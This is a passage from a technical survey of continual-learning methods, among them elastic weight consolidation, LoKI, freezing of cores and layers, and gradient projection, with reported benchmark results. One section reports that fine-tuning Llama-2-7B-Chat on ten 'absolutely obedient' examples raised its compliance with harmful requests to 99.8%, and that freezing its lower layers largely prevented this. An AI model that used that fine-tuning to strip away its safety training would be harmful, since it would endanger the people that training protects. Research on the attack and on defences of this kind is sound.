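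Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of such errors in their own method. They trained an agent on the Atari game Breakout and then added random noise to its weights. Noise that was scaled down on weights with high Fisher values did less harm than uniform noise, so the Fisher values were informative. They also added noise only where the Fisher values implied it would have no effect, but this did as much harm as the scaled-down noise. They concluded that the method underestimated the importance of certain weights.

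One possible reason is that weights can matter as a group even when they don't matter individually. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) ranks weights by size instead of Fisher information and finds this pattern in image classifiers, where the smaller weights made a growing contribution as a group.

The score also depends on how the weights are scaled between layers. We saw that doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. It also makes the output half as sensitive to each incoming weight and twice as sensitive to each outgoing one. Since Fisher values square the sensitivity, the incoming weights' scores fall to a quarter and the outgoing weights' scores quadruple. A rule that freezes the highest-scoring 1% of weights could therefore freeze different weights in two networks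 that compute the same function.

EWC's penalty avoids this problem. After the doubling, a 10% change to an incoming weight is twice as large as before, so its square is four times as large, which cancels the lower Fisher value. Penalizing changes to weights can therefore give different results from freezing them, even when both methods use the same scores.

### Early successes

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. For each new task, they chose a random rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to every image, so the network had to learn the ten digits again. Ordinary training made the network forget the earlier arrangements. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned a long sequence of tasks, and its error rate grew only modestly.

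They then trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, switching between games and sometimes returning to earlier ones. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. The total stayed below 1 without EWC. Agents trained with EWC learned several games but did not match ten separately trained networks. These agents combined EWC with a few weights reserved for each game, a module that recognised which game they were playing, and a separate store of recent experience for each game.

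These experiments also provide some evidence that the scores reflect what a task involves. When two digit tasks differed only in a small square of pixels, their Fisher values were similar throughout the network. When most of the pixels were shuffled, the values overlapped much less in the early layers but remained similar near the output, where both tasks use the same ten labels. However, the scores did not show what any particular weight did.

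Results also depend on how researchers calculate the Fisher values, which the original paper does not explain in detail. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five ways to calculate them. The exact calculation considers every answer the network might give, while the empirical Fisher uses only the correct answer. A faster version, probably the most common in continual learning, adds up the gradients of a batch of examples before squaring. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, squaring first gives an average of 1, but adding first gives 0.

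Van de Ven divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five tasks and trained a network on one task at a time. Average accuracy after the last task was 69.5% without EWC, 83.4% with the batch version and 84.9% with the exact one. The exact version still reached 84.6% when it was calculated from only 500 old examples. On a simpler digit task, all the versions worked about equally well at their best settings, but the batch version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger.

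These are substantial gains from protecting weights. But the network had a separate output layer for each task and was given the correct one to use, so it only had to distinguish between two classes at a time.

### Telling old classes from new ones

A network that learns cats and dogs first and cars and ships later may need to tell a cat from a car, although it never saw the two together in training. Even if the computation for cats is protected, the car output can still score higher than the cat output on a picture of a cat. The fruit program had the same problem when its lemon score was intact but the new banana output scored higher.

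Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, tested EWC in this harder setting, without storing any old pictures. They also tested Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which scores a weight by how much it affects the overall size of the network's outputs, and EWC-DR, their own correction to EWC. The table gives accuracy over all 100 classes after the last task:

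| Dataset and order of classes | EWC | MAS | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: 50 classes, then 5 tasks of 10 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-100: 20 tasks of 5 | 5.5% | 13.2% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-Subset: 50 classes, then 5 tasks of 10 | 11.4% | 21.1% | 66.2% |

Ordinary EWC did poorly, and even the corrected version was right less than a fifth of the time after 20 equal tasks.

Liu and Chang attribute much of EWC's weakness to vanishing gradients. They examine the last layer, where each class has its own weights and a raw score that the network converts into a probability. For the weights of class k, the empirical Fisher value is proportional to (pₖ − yₖ)², where pₖ is the class's probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident and correct, these differences are all close to zero, so EWC gives the weights little protection when the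 network has learned the task well.

MAS avoids vanishing gradients but has another weakness, which Liu and Chang call redundant protection. It multiplies a weight's effect on its class's raw score by the size of that score, even if the score is strongly negative. EWC-DR reverses the sign of every raw score before calculating the Fisher values, so that a confident correct answer looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. The effect of the three rules is easy to calculate for one picture and three classes. The last three rows give the factor by which each rule scales the importance of a class's weights:

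| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| Probability | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.00004 |
| EWC | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | almost 0 |
| MAS | 0.55 | 0 | 0.83 |
| EWC-DR | 1.00 | almost 0 | 0.99 |

EWC gives class 1, the correct class, almost no protection, and MAS gives the most protection to class 3, which has almost no chance of being chosen. EWC-DR restores the protection of class 1 but protects class 3 just as strongly, because class 3's raw score is the most negative and so becomes the largest after the reversal. Liu and Chang consider it rare for one class to dominate like this, and with 100 classes the reversed probabilities may usually be more spread out.

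The correction also helped a model that handles both pictures and text. Liu and Chang trained it on four tasks in turn. The second was to judge whether a statement about two photographs was true, where guessing scores 50%. After the fourth task, accuracy on the second had fallen from 72.9% to 52.1% with EWC, but only from 72.8% to 66.5% with EWC-DR. The model learned the fourth task equally well with either method. Even with EWC-DR, though, accuracy on the first task, answering questions about pictures, fell from 67.7% to 33.6%.

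### EWC as a constraint

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, reaches the same penalty without Bayes' rule or any assumption about curvature. Training on the new task should keep some chosen quantity unchanged for every old example. If that quantity is the example's loss, with gradient gₙ for example n, then a small weight change δ alters it by about gₙᵀδ. Squaring these changes and averaging them gives

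average of (gₙᵀδ)² = δᵀ(average of gₙgₙᵀ)δ

The matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher matrix. This derivation shows that EWC protects the loss on old examples to a first approximation. It also shows that well-learned examples hardly count, because a small change in the weights hardly alters their loss.

In the one-weight model, an example whose correct label the network gives a probability of 0.99 adds (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001 to the empirical Fisher value. A mislabelled example, whose assigned label the network gives a probability of 0.01, adds about 0.98, which is 9,801 times as much. A high score can therefore come from examples the network has failed to learn.

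Wiest observed this in small networks trained to separate two classes of points. When 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, the mislabelled examples supplied 78% of the total importance. Wiest's correction, IEWC, divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output, with a small constant added to the divisor. This reduced the mislabelled examples' share to 5.4%.

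The low score of a well-learned example is right for tiny changes, which are harmless there, but training on a new task can make large ones. In the model with one weight, suppose θ falls from 4.6 to −1, so that the probability of "yes" drops from 0.99 to 0.27. Even the exact Fisher value, about 0.0099, gives a predicted KL divergence of only 0.16, while the true figure is 1.25.

Wiest compared IEWC with EWC on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic pictures of objects, using ten orders of the classes and choosing λ on separate data. IEWC was more accurate by 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). On TRACE, a set of language tasks, the two methods did not clearly differ.

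In Wiest's broader comparison on ImageNet-R, using each method's best setting, accuracy was 29.0% without protection, 59.8% with EWC, 56.9% with EWC-DR and 63.3% with IEWC. Ordinary EWC worked well here, and Liu and Chang's correction, EWC-DR, slightly reduced accuracy. Wiest used a vision transformer, while Liu and Chang trained a smaller convolutional network from scratch, so the size of the vanishing-gradient problem may depend on the model and how long it trains. With Qwen2.5-3B on TRACE, EWC raised the average score only from 57.6% to 59.7%.

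IEWC shares another limitation with EWC. Both methods summarise an old task in one fixed matrix, averaged over all the task's inputs and usually reduced to the diagonal. Wiest points out that this summary can hide weights that matter only for some inputs. If the network needs a weight to answer only one question in a thousand, that weight could have a very low average score.

### LoKI

A method can also use importance scores to choose which weights to train, and freeze the rest. Wang, Ping and colleagues do this for language models in *LoKI*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They draw on the idea that MLP layers store knowledge, and look for parts of those layers that contribute little and so could hold new knowledge with little damage to the old.

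LoKI works with the second weight matrix of each MLP. It treats each row of this matrix as a "knowledge vector", although a row contains all the weights through which the MLP's neurons write to one coordinate of the residual stream. The method has three stages:

1. It scores every row on questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, in much the same way as the search for knowledge neurons scored neurons.
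2. In each layer, it selects the same number of rows, choosing those that most often have the lowest scores.
3. It trains only the selected rows on the new task.

The selection changed little when a reduced set of questions was scored instead of all of MMLU, with 97.6% of the choices staying the same. But a row of this matrix is a strange unit of knowledge, because rotating the residual stream would mix all the coordinates without changing the model's behaviour.

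Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to call software functions and measured the average relative loss on six general tests. They compared LoKI with LoRA and two variants of LoRA:

| Method | Function-calling accuracy | Average loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 58.3% | 16.1% |
| DoRA | 58.9% | 4.9% |
| PiSSA | 54.0% | 48.9% |
| LoKI, 10% of rows | 56.8% | 0.3% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows | 58.9% | 1.2% |

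LoKI with 30% of the rows learned the task as well as DoRA and forgot less, although it trained 563 million weights and DoRA trained only 43 million. This is good evidence for protection by freezing.

However, the averages can hide losses on individual tests. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to rank search results. Training 30% of the rows led to an average loss of 0.5%, but that average included a 24% relative gain on a test of common sense and an 18% loss on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The runs with more trainable rows also used lower learning rates, which reduce forgetting by themselves.

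The scores help identify which rows hold knowledge, but the lowest-scoring rows matter too. Setting the highest-scoring 1% of rows in Llama to zero reduced performance on the general tests by 36.7% on average, compared with 11.4% for the lowest-scoring 1%.

The most revealing comparison trained 10% of Qwen's rows each time. Choosing the lowest-scoring rows within each layer led to a loss of 8.9%. When rows were chosen from the whole model instead, the loss was 30.5% for the lowest-scoring rows and 39.0% for the highest-scoring ones. Spreading the trainable rows evenly over the layers helped much more than choosing low scores over high ones. Wang and colleagues' main results do not include a random choice of rows spread evenly over the layers, which is the control needed to show how much the scores add.

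*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) proposes almost the opposite of LoKI, training only the weights of "keystone" neurons, which have an unusually large influence on the model. The hypothesis is that this will preserve other abilities better than training the whole model. If both strategies can work, the benefit may come partly from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

### Good retention without good scores

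*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) supports this explanation for factual knowledge. The researchers trained different parts of a language model on new facts while freezing the rest. In each setup, the model forgot less when it learned fewer new facts. Training the whole model, or all of its MLP layers, lowered accuracy on the facts used to measure forgetting by 15 percentage points. To show that a score identifies the right weights, researchers therefore have to compare methods that learn the new task equally well.

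Where the protected weights are in the network can still matter. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze one group of weights at a time during fine-tuning and measured how much less the model forgot. Output embeddings are the weights that give each token its score, and the paper traces forgetting mainly to those of tokens that never appear in the new data. Freezing the input embeddings of the same tokens had practically no effect. Freezing an equal number of weights in the body of the model reduced forgetting by 0.4% to 12.3% in five of the settings.

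The weights behind this forgetting receive very small gradients from the new data. A small gradient does not ensure a small change, because Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Freezing weights with similarly small gradients elsewhere in the model made little difference, so a score based only on gradient size would not be enough to identify the harmful changes.

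Evidence that weights or neurons have specific roles is stronger when researchers test whether the ones they select affect one task more than others. In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, Leng and Xiong used gradients to find neurons associated with particular tasks, then checked them by switching them off and by fine-tuning. The overlap between two tasks' neurons was strongly associated with how well learning carried over from one task to the other, which suggests that the neuron scores capture something about the tasks. But *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that neither neuron scores nor a small set of selected weights shows that a model contains causally independent modules.

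### Scores that change during fine-tuning

EWC and LoKI calculate their scores before training on the new task. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parameter Importance is Not Static* that such scores go out of date. They fine-tuned language models in stages on mathematics, logic, programming and conversation. Every 500 steps, they froze the 1% of weights with the largest recent squared gradients and released any that no longer qualified.

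In Llama 3 8B, the weights that were in both the first and last frozen sets made up 44.7% of the weights in at least one of them. If the two sets were the same size, they shared about 62% of their weights, so only about 38% of the original weights had been replaced. Lin and colleagues overstate the change when they conclude from the 44.7% overlap that more than half had been replaced.

Updating the frozen set improved the results on all four models tested. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 55.6% with ordinary training on all the tasks together, 59.2% with a fixed set of frozen weights and 61.8% with an updated set. Part of the overall benefit came from adjusting the weights' scores for differences between layers. With that adjustment, a fixed set averaged 7.82 out of 10 across the tasks, compared with 7.68 without it and 7.98 for the full method. The main comparisons do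 not include a randomly chosen frozen set of the same size.

The changing scores do not necessarily mean that old skills moved to other weights. Lin and colleagues calculate these scores from the data the model is currently learning, and the frozen set changed noticeably whenever the task changed. A weight that an old skill still needs could lose its protection because the new task does not use it.

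Two studies compare base models with the assistants trained from them, and their results seem to conflict. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks. In Llama 3.2 1B, the base and assistant versions shared 17 neurons for refusals, 29 for capital cities and 39 for grammatical agreement. In Qwen2.5-3B, they shared 28, 58 and 24. The important neurons remained concentrated in the same layers, but most of the individual neurons were different.

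By contrast, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that neurons largely keep their importance. In two mixture-of-experts models, the median correlation between neurons' importance before and after the first stage of fine-tuning was 0.97 for OLMoE and 0.85 for Instella. After that stage, the medians were above 0.99.

Both results can be true, because the correlation across all neurons can be high even when the top 200 change a lot. The studies also used different models and measures of importance. The top-ranked neurons matter most for protection, so the low overlap is more worrying. But the low overlap could be partly due to an unreliable search. Repeating the search on the same model with fresh examples would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning.

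*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to choose neurons by how important they will be after fine-tuning, without fine-tuning the model first. It uses gradients on the new task to estimate the direction in which the weights will move, extrapolates to where training should end, and scores the model's components at that point. The method selects which components to train for a new task. A protection method would also have to predict which components the old skill will depend on once the rest of the network has changed.

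## Does freezing a weight preserve the computation it takes part in?

As the lemon network showed, freezing a weight does not stop its inputs from changing. The consequences are easiest to see in a network with only two weights:

output = 3 × (2 × x)

Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, 2 and 3, so an input of 1 gives 6. If we freeze the 3 and further training changes the 2 to −2, the same input gives −6. Changing the 3 to −3 would restore the output to 6, but freezing prevents that change.

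If we freeze the 2 instead, the inner result stays at 2 × x, though changing the other weight can still change the output.

### Isolated and exposed cores

Aguilar calls a group of frozen neurons a core. The core is isolated if no path leads into it from weights that are still training, and exposed otherwise. A developer can isolate a core by freezing everything that feeds into it, or by cutting the connections that come from trainable neurons.

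Cutting the connections from trainable neurons to frozen ones immediately changes what the frozen neurons compute. Suppose a frozen neuron computes 1 × a + 0.1 × b, where a comes from another frozen neuron and b from a trainable one. Removing the second connection changes the result by 0.1 × b, but later changes to b no longer affect it. Connections from frozen neurons to trainable ones can stay, so the trainable neurons can still use what the frozen ones compute.

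Mobahi and Bartlett (2026), in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, use this approach in a method called DEFT:

1. DEFT estimates how much each neuron contributes to its layer and assigns the largest contributors to the core.
2. It merges core neurons that do nearly the same job, which frees some of them for the new task.
3. It sets every connection from a trainable neuron into the core to zero and keeps it there.
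4. It trains the neurons outside the core on the new task.

Mobahi and Bartlett tested DEFT on image classifiers that had learned to distinguish 20 kinds of object, where guessing scores 5%. They then trained the classifiers to read the digits in photographs of house numbers:

| What could change | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.1% | 7.5% |
| All weights, with an EWC penalty | 93.9% | 6.7% |
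| Normalisation settings and a new output layer | 81.9% | 5.4% |
| Neurons outside the DEFT core | 89.8% | 52.1% |
| A new output layer only | 36.1% | 63.1% |

The most informative result is in the third row, where Mobahi and Bartlett froze all the convolutional and dense weights below the output layer and trained only the numbers that rescale and shift each channel's signal. Performance on the old task still fell almost to chance, because rescaling the signals in one layer changes the inputs to the frozen weights in the next.

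### The same core with its paths open

To separate the effect of isolation from the choice of neurons, Aguilar tested the same cores with and without the cuts. The experiment used VGG-8, a small convolutional network, and 20 transfers from objects to digits like those in Mobahi and Bartlett's study. Besides DEFT's own choice of neurons and a random one, Aguilar tried a score called removal-value:

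Φ = Nc / (E − c)

Here c is the neuron's contribution, which is the size of its outgoing weights times its typical activation. N is the number of neurons in the layer, and E is the sum of their contributions. The score roughly compares the neuron's contribution with the average of the others.

With 70% of the neurons frozen, accuracy on the old objects was:

| How Aguilar chose the core | Paths cut | Paths open |
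|---|---|---|
| Removal-value | 57.3% | 5.6% |
| DEFT | 52.1% | 5.1% |
| Random | 8.7% | 7.0% |

All six versions learned the digits about equally well, with around 81% accuracy. A carefully chosen core was useless while its incoming connections were intact, and cutting those connections did little for a random core. A random core probably fails because the cut removes many signals that its neurons need. A well-chosen core receives little from the neurons on the other side of the cut.

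The core also has to be large. With 40% of the neurons frozen, the best isolated core retained only 18.5%. An unfrozen network trained at a twentieth of the learning rate retained 32.6% and learned the digits just as well.

### Why most transformer cores are exposed

In a transformer, the residual stream makes isolation much harder. The MLP neurons in layer ℓ receive a normalised version of

h = e + (A₁ + M₁) + … + (Aₗ₋₁ + Mₗ₋₁) + Aₗ

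where e is the token's embedding, and each A and M is what one layer's attention and MLP add to the stream. Freezing a neuron's own weights leaves every term in this sum free to change. Cutting off only the trainable contributions is difficult, because the neuron receives their total and not the separate terms.

Aguilar froze a core of MLP neurons in the language model Qwen3-1.7B and measured where the changes in their inputs came from. About 49% of the change came from attention, about 27% from the trainable MLP neurons, and 24% from other frozen neurons, whose outputs changed because their own inputs had changed.

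Cutting only the direct connections between MLP neurons barely helps. Aguilar tried this with DINOv3, a vision transformer, while training it to recognise objects from three-dimensional point clouds. With a DEFT core, its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 72.8% to 4.4% with the cuts and to 3.0% without them.

### Freezing the weights that would disturb the rest

If a developer can't isolate a core, another option is to freeze the weights whose changes would cause the most disturbance. Aguilar's score for this is called drift-value. In a matrix that computes y = Wx, changing the weight from input j to output i by δ changes yᵢ by δxⱼ, and the next steps in the layer multiply that change by some factor rᵢ. If training moves all weights by similar amounts in unrelated directions, the expected squared disturbance from each weight is proportional to

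πᵢⱼ = rᵢ² × average of xⱼ²

For example, a weight whose squared input averages 4 and whose rᵢ² is 0.5 scores 2. A weight whose squared input averages 0.1 and whose rᵢ² is 2 scores 0.2, so the first is a better candidate for freezing. The score does not depend on the weight's current value. Calculating the scores takes one run of the model over some sample text, without the gradients that Fisher scores require.

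Aguilar's overall policy, Guarded Freezing, uses removal-value when the paths into a core can be cut and drift-value when they can't. In transformers, it freezes all attention weights first and then the highest-scoring MLP weights.

Aguilar tested the policy by teaching Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts, at a learning rate high enough to cause heavy forgetting. Retention was the model's lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, where guessing scores about 25%. The table averages nine runs, and each version that froze MLP weights froze 35.2% of them:

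| What Aguilar froze | Retention |
|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 57.7% |
| Nothing | 26.3% |
| Attention | 35.6% |
| Attention and random MLP weights | 42.6% |
| Attention and MLP weights with high Wanda scores | 45.8% |
| Attention and MLP weights with high drift-values | 50.2% |
| Attention and MLP weights with high Fisher scores | 51.1% |

All the trained versions learned about 99% of the new facts, so the comparison is fair. Drift-value and Fisher were too close to tell which was better. Wanda, a score designed for choosing which weights to remove, multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input. In a closely matched run, ranking weights by their inputs alone retained 49.2%, so including weight size seems to worsen the choice of which weights to freeze.

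### How much does the choice of weights add?

Drift-value freezing retained 23.9 percentage points more than ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing attention accounts for 9.3 of these points, and freezing random MLP weights adds 7.0. Choosing the MLP weights by drift-value instead of at random adds the remaining 7.6, about a third of the total. So the choice of weights matters, but most of the benefit comes from freezing large parts of the network without scoring individual weights.

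The learning rate matters just as much. When Aguilar halved it and froze nothing, retention rose from 26.3% to 40.5%, and the model still learned 99% of the facts. At this rate, freezing attention and random MLP weights retained about 52%, slightly more than drift-value had retained at the higher rate. Drift-value retained about 55% at the lower rate, but by Aguilar's criterion this advantage over random weights was too small to count as clear.

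This fits a pattern that Aguilar found across 15 combinations of model, training settings and number of frozen weights. Drift-value's advantage over random freezing was between 20% and 46% of the loss that remained after freezing attention, so choosing weights carefully helps little when training does little damage.

The choice of which weights to freeze mattered more in the vision transformer. Image accuracy was 2.5% with nothing frozen, 9.7% with attention frozen, 18.7% with random MLP weights frozen as well, and 44.0% when drift-value scores were used to choose the MLP weights. So about three fifths of the improvement came from using the scores. But Aguilar did much better by freezing the whole original network and adding new neurons. This kept image accuracy at 72.5%, almost its original level, and the model learned the point clouds nearly as well.

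Even when drift-value works, it seems to find weights that carry strong signals of any kind, rather than the weights that represent particular concepts. When Aguilar recalculated the scores for Qwen3-1.7B using random tokens instead of meaningful text, retention was almost unchanged, at 50.3% compared with 50.0%.

### How long the scores stay valid

The set of highest-scoring weights changes during training, but less than some results in the previous section suggested. After 40 rounds of training on two Qwen models, Aguilar recalculated the scores and compared the new selections with the original ones. They differed in 14% to 15% of their weights under drift-value and 29% to 36% under Fisher. These percentages are converted from Aguilar's overlap measure.

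The set of selected weights changes somewhat even without training. When Aguilar scored the same model with different sample texts, about 6% of the drift-value selection and 18% of the Fisher selection changed. Unstable scores can therefore be mistaken for knowledge moving around the network.

Outdated scores reduced retention in one of the longer experiments. After 160 rounds on Qwen2.5-1.5B, drift-value retained 4.3 points more than Fisher when both used their original selections. Updating the Fisher selection every 20 rounds removed the difference. On Qwen3-1.7B, the two methods were never clearly different.

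### What happens to the features

An exposed core may receive features that have changed in ways the network could still repair. Masip and colleagues separate repairable from irreparable damage with a measure of how much of a layer's space a feature has to itself, which they call its allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

Each φ is a feature vector, and the dot means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The sum runs over all the features, including feature i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. If its capacity is below 1, a linear readout of the feature also picks up some of the others.

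In the earlier layer with two neurons and three features, each feature starts with a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.67. The table shows what happens when only feature 1 changes:

| Feature 1's vector | Capacity of feature 1 | Capacity of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), as before | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Turns to (1, 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Fades to (0.5, 0) | 0.33 | 0.76 |

When feature 1 turns, as in the earlier example, feature 3 loses the most capacity. When feature 1 fades, feature 1 itself loses half its capacity and its neighbour gains some. Later layers cannot restore the lost capacity.

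If all the features are at right angles, fading or rotating them together leaves every capacity at 1, so only the readout needs repair. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment. It happened in the network with two weights, where one weight changed from 2 to −2 and the other, frozen at 3, could not change to compensate.

Masip and colleagues' simplified model trains the feature vectors directly. For a new task with readout vector w and learning rate η, each training step changes feature i by

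Δφᵢ = −η × average of [(prediction − target) × fᵢ(x)] × w

This explains the best and worst cases mentioned earlier. A feature that never appears in the new data is safe because its strength fᵢ(x) is always zero. It can still fade if training uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. A feature with opposite roles in the two tasks changes a lot because it causes large errors.

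In simulations where both tasks used all the same features, the old tasks lost 36% of their performance when the features were active but irrelevant to the new task, 33% when the features had opposite roles, and 21% when they had the same role. In the same-role case, the features remained almost perfectly readable, but their vectors had grown, so the old readouts overestimated them.

Depth made forgetting worse in these simulations, even when the tasks shared no features. In a deep network, several layers together determine each feature vector, so changing any one of those layers can change the vector.

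Masip and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer on five pairs of image classes in turn. Each pair had its own output layer, or readout, which was in effect frozen during later training. Accuracy on earlier pairs still fell. The researchers then built new readouts to match the changed feature vectors, which restored accuracy for the first pair but helped only slightly with the others. They concluded that most of the damage came from fading. The experiment is small and relies on an auxiliary network that finds the features only approximately.

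Overlap with other features does not always lead to forgetting. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained networks on artificial signals made from known features, with far fewer dimensions than features. They tracked each feature's strength (the length of its vector) and overlap (the sum of the squared projections of the other vectors onto its direction). Weak features with a lot of overlap faded most, while strong features tended to last even when they overlapped heavily.

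This agrees with the capacity formula, which we can rewrite as C = R² / (R² + S), where R is a feature's strength and S is the overlap. With an overlap of 0.5, a feature of strength 1 has a capacity of 0.67, and one of strength 0.5 has a capacity of 0.33. But Wasilewski and colleagues measured strength rather than accuracy, and they mixed old examples into training, which itself reduces forgetting.

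If the same holds in larger networks, weak features need protection most. A rule that freezes the neurons with the largest contributions could easily leave these features outside the core.

### Freezing from the bottom up

The lowest layers of a transformer can be an exception to the problem of exposed cores, because each layer receives input only from the embeddings and the layers below it. If a developer freezes the embeddings and the lowest few layers, no trainable weight feeds into them, so they compute exactly the same activations for a given text as before. Freezing the layers but not the embeddings would leave the core exposed, because training could still change its inputs.

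Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) froze both in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a language model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it facts about another 20,000 invented people. Within 150 steps of this new training, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

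The model still had most of the knowledge. Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on questions about half of the people it had learned about earlier, then tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when they did this early in the new training, and to 96% when they did it at the end. They call this spurious forgetting because the model had kept the facts but lost its method of answering the questions. This resembles readout misalignment, though they did not track individual features.

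After ordinary training, accuracy on the old questions was 11%, and EWC raised it to only 13%. Freezing the embeddings and the lowest seven layers, and stopping once the model had learned the new facts, raised it to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old questions raised it to 77%. The model learned more than 99% of the new material in each case.

The frozen layers processed the old questions exactly as before, yet the model still got more than half of the questions wrong. All the remaining forgetting must have come from the layers above. An isolated core can therefore preserve its own computation without preserving the behaviour that depends on it.

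Zheng and colleagues also tested whether freezing could protect safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to act as an absolutely obedient assistant, then measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

| Frozen layers | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Lowest 3 | 79.6% |
| Lowest 6 | 1.2% |

Freezing six of the model's 32 layers had a very large effect. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues restored almost all of the lost safety by training on just ten refusals, so the fine-tuning had probably not erased the model's knowledge of harm. However, their main results don't show how well the model with six frozen layers learned its new role, so some of the protection may have come from preventing that learning. They also say they do not intend the method as a defence against attacks.

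Freezing more layers was not always better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on eight tasks in turn, averaged 47.4% with no frozen layers, 53.2% with three and 51.9% with six. When the same model was taught a series of new facts, freezing six layers from the start lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%. Freezing only the lowest layer, and only after the first set of facts, raised it to 70.9%. Apparently, the model had to change its lower layers to learn the new format, but did better when they were kept fixed afterwards.

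## Does keeping updates away from protected directions work?

Freezing fixes individual weights, but an old skill often depends on a combination of weights. In an earlier example, the loss on the old task rose by ½(Δ₁ − Δ₂)², so only the difference between the changes to two weights mattered. Projection methods can protect such a combination by removing the part of each update that lies in a protected subspace of parameter space.

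Suppose the columns of a matrix U span the protected subspace, and that they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The projector is P = UUᵀ, and the method replaces each update g with

g − Pg

In the example, the protected direction is (1, −1)/√2. If the training update is (2, 0), its component along that direction is (1, −1), and removing it leaves (1, 1). Both weights then rise by 1, so their difference stays the same, as does the old loss.

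### From stored gradients to stored inputs

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, protect the directions that would change a network's answers to old examples. For each old example in a sample, they store the gradient of the correct class's raw score with respect to all the weights. A small step at right angles to this gradient leaves the score almost unchanged. They use the score instead of the loss to avoid the vanishing gradients that weaken EWC.

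If g is the new task's gradient and g̃ is what remains after projection, a small step along −g̃ still lowers the new task's loss, at a rate of ‖g̃‖². Learning stops only if the whole gradient lies in the protected subspace.

Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five digit-recognition tasks in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Afterwards, accuracy on the first task was 60.6% with ordinary training, 64.5% with EWC and 79.5% with orthogonal gradient descent. A method that stored old examples reached 85.5%, and training on all the tasks together reached 93.2%. The network learned the fifth task as well with orthogonal gradient descent as with ordinary training.

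*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that storing gradients takes a lot of memory, because each one has as many numbers as the network has weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, 200 gradients would contain 1.4 trillion numbers. The gradients also go out of date as the weights change, and recalculating them would require the old data. Farajtabar and colleagues call this an inherent limitation, and found that the method works less well with large learning rates. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2020), Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama proved that the method is robust to forgetting in an idealised regime where these gradients stay constant during training, but they also found that changes in the gradients matter in practice.

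Gradient projection memory stores much less. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from the fact that the gradient for a layer y = Wx is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal from the layers above. They record each layer's inputs on old examples, find the main directions of these inputs by singular value decomposition, and store them as the columns of a matrix M. They then replace each update G with

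G − GMMᵀ

The layer's response to the protected inputs therefore stays the same. If we protect the lemon network's input direction for yellowness, (1, 0), the update (0.5, 0.2; −0.3, 0.4) becomes (0, 0.2; 0, 0.4), which can change the first layer's response to roundness but not to yellowness. The lemon network needed this stronger rule because freezing a single piece of the matrix was too weak.

Such a rule can also prevent the drift that ruins exposed cores. If every trainable layer follows it exactly, the first layer gives the same outputs for old examples, so the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on up the network. But old examples may use nearly every input direction, which would leave little room for learning. Saha and colleagues therefore protect only enough directions to account for a chosen share of the inputs' total squared size. Updates can still change the weights along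 the remaining directions, so the protection is approximate.

### Editing facts in the null space

*AlphaEdit* applies the same idea to ROME and similar methods for editing facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict each edit in three steps:

1. They run 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and collect the inputs to the MLP matrix W as the columns of a matrix K₀.
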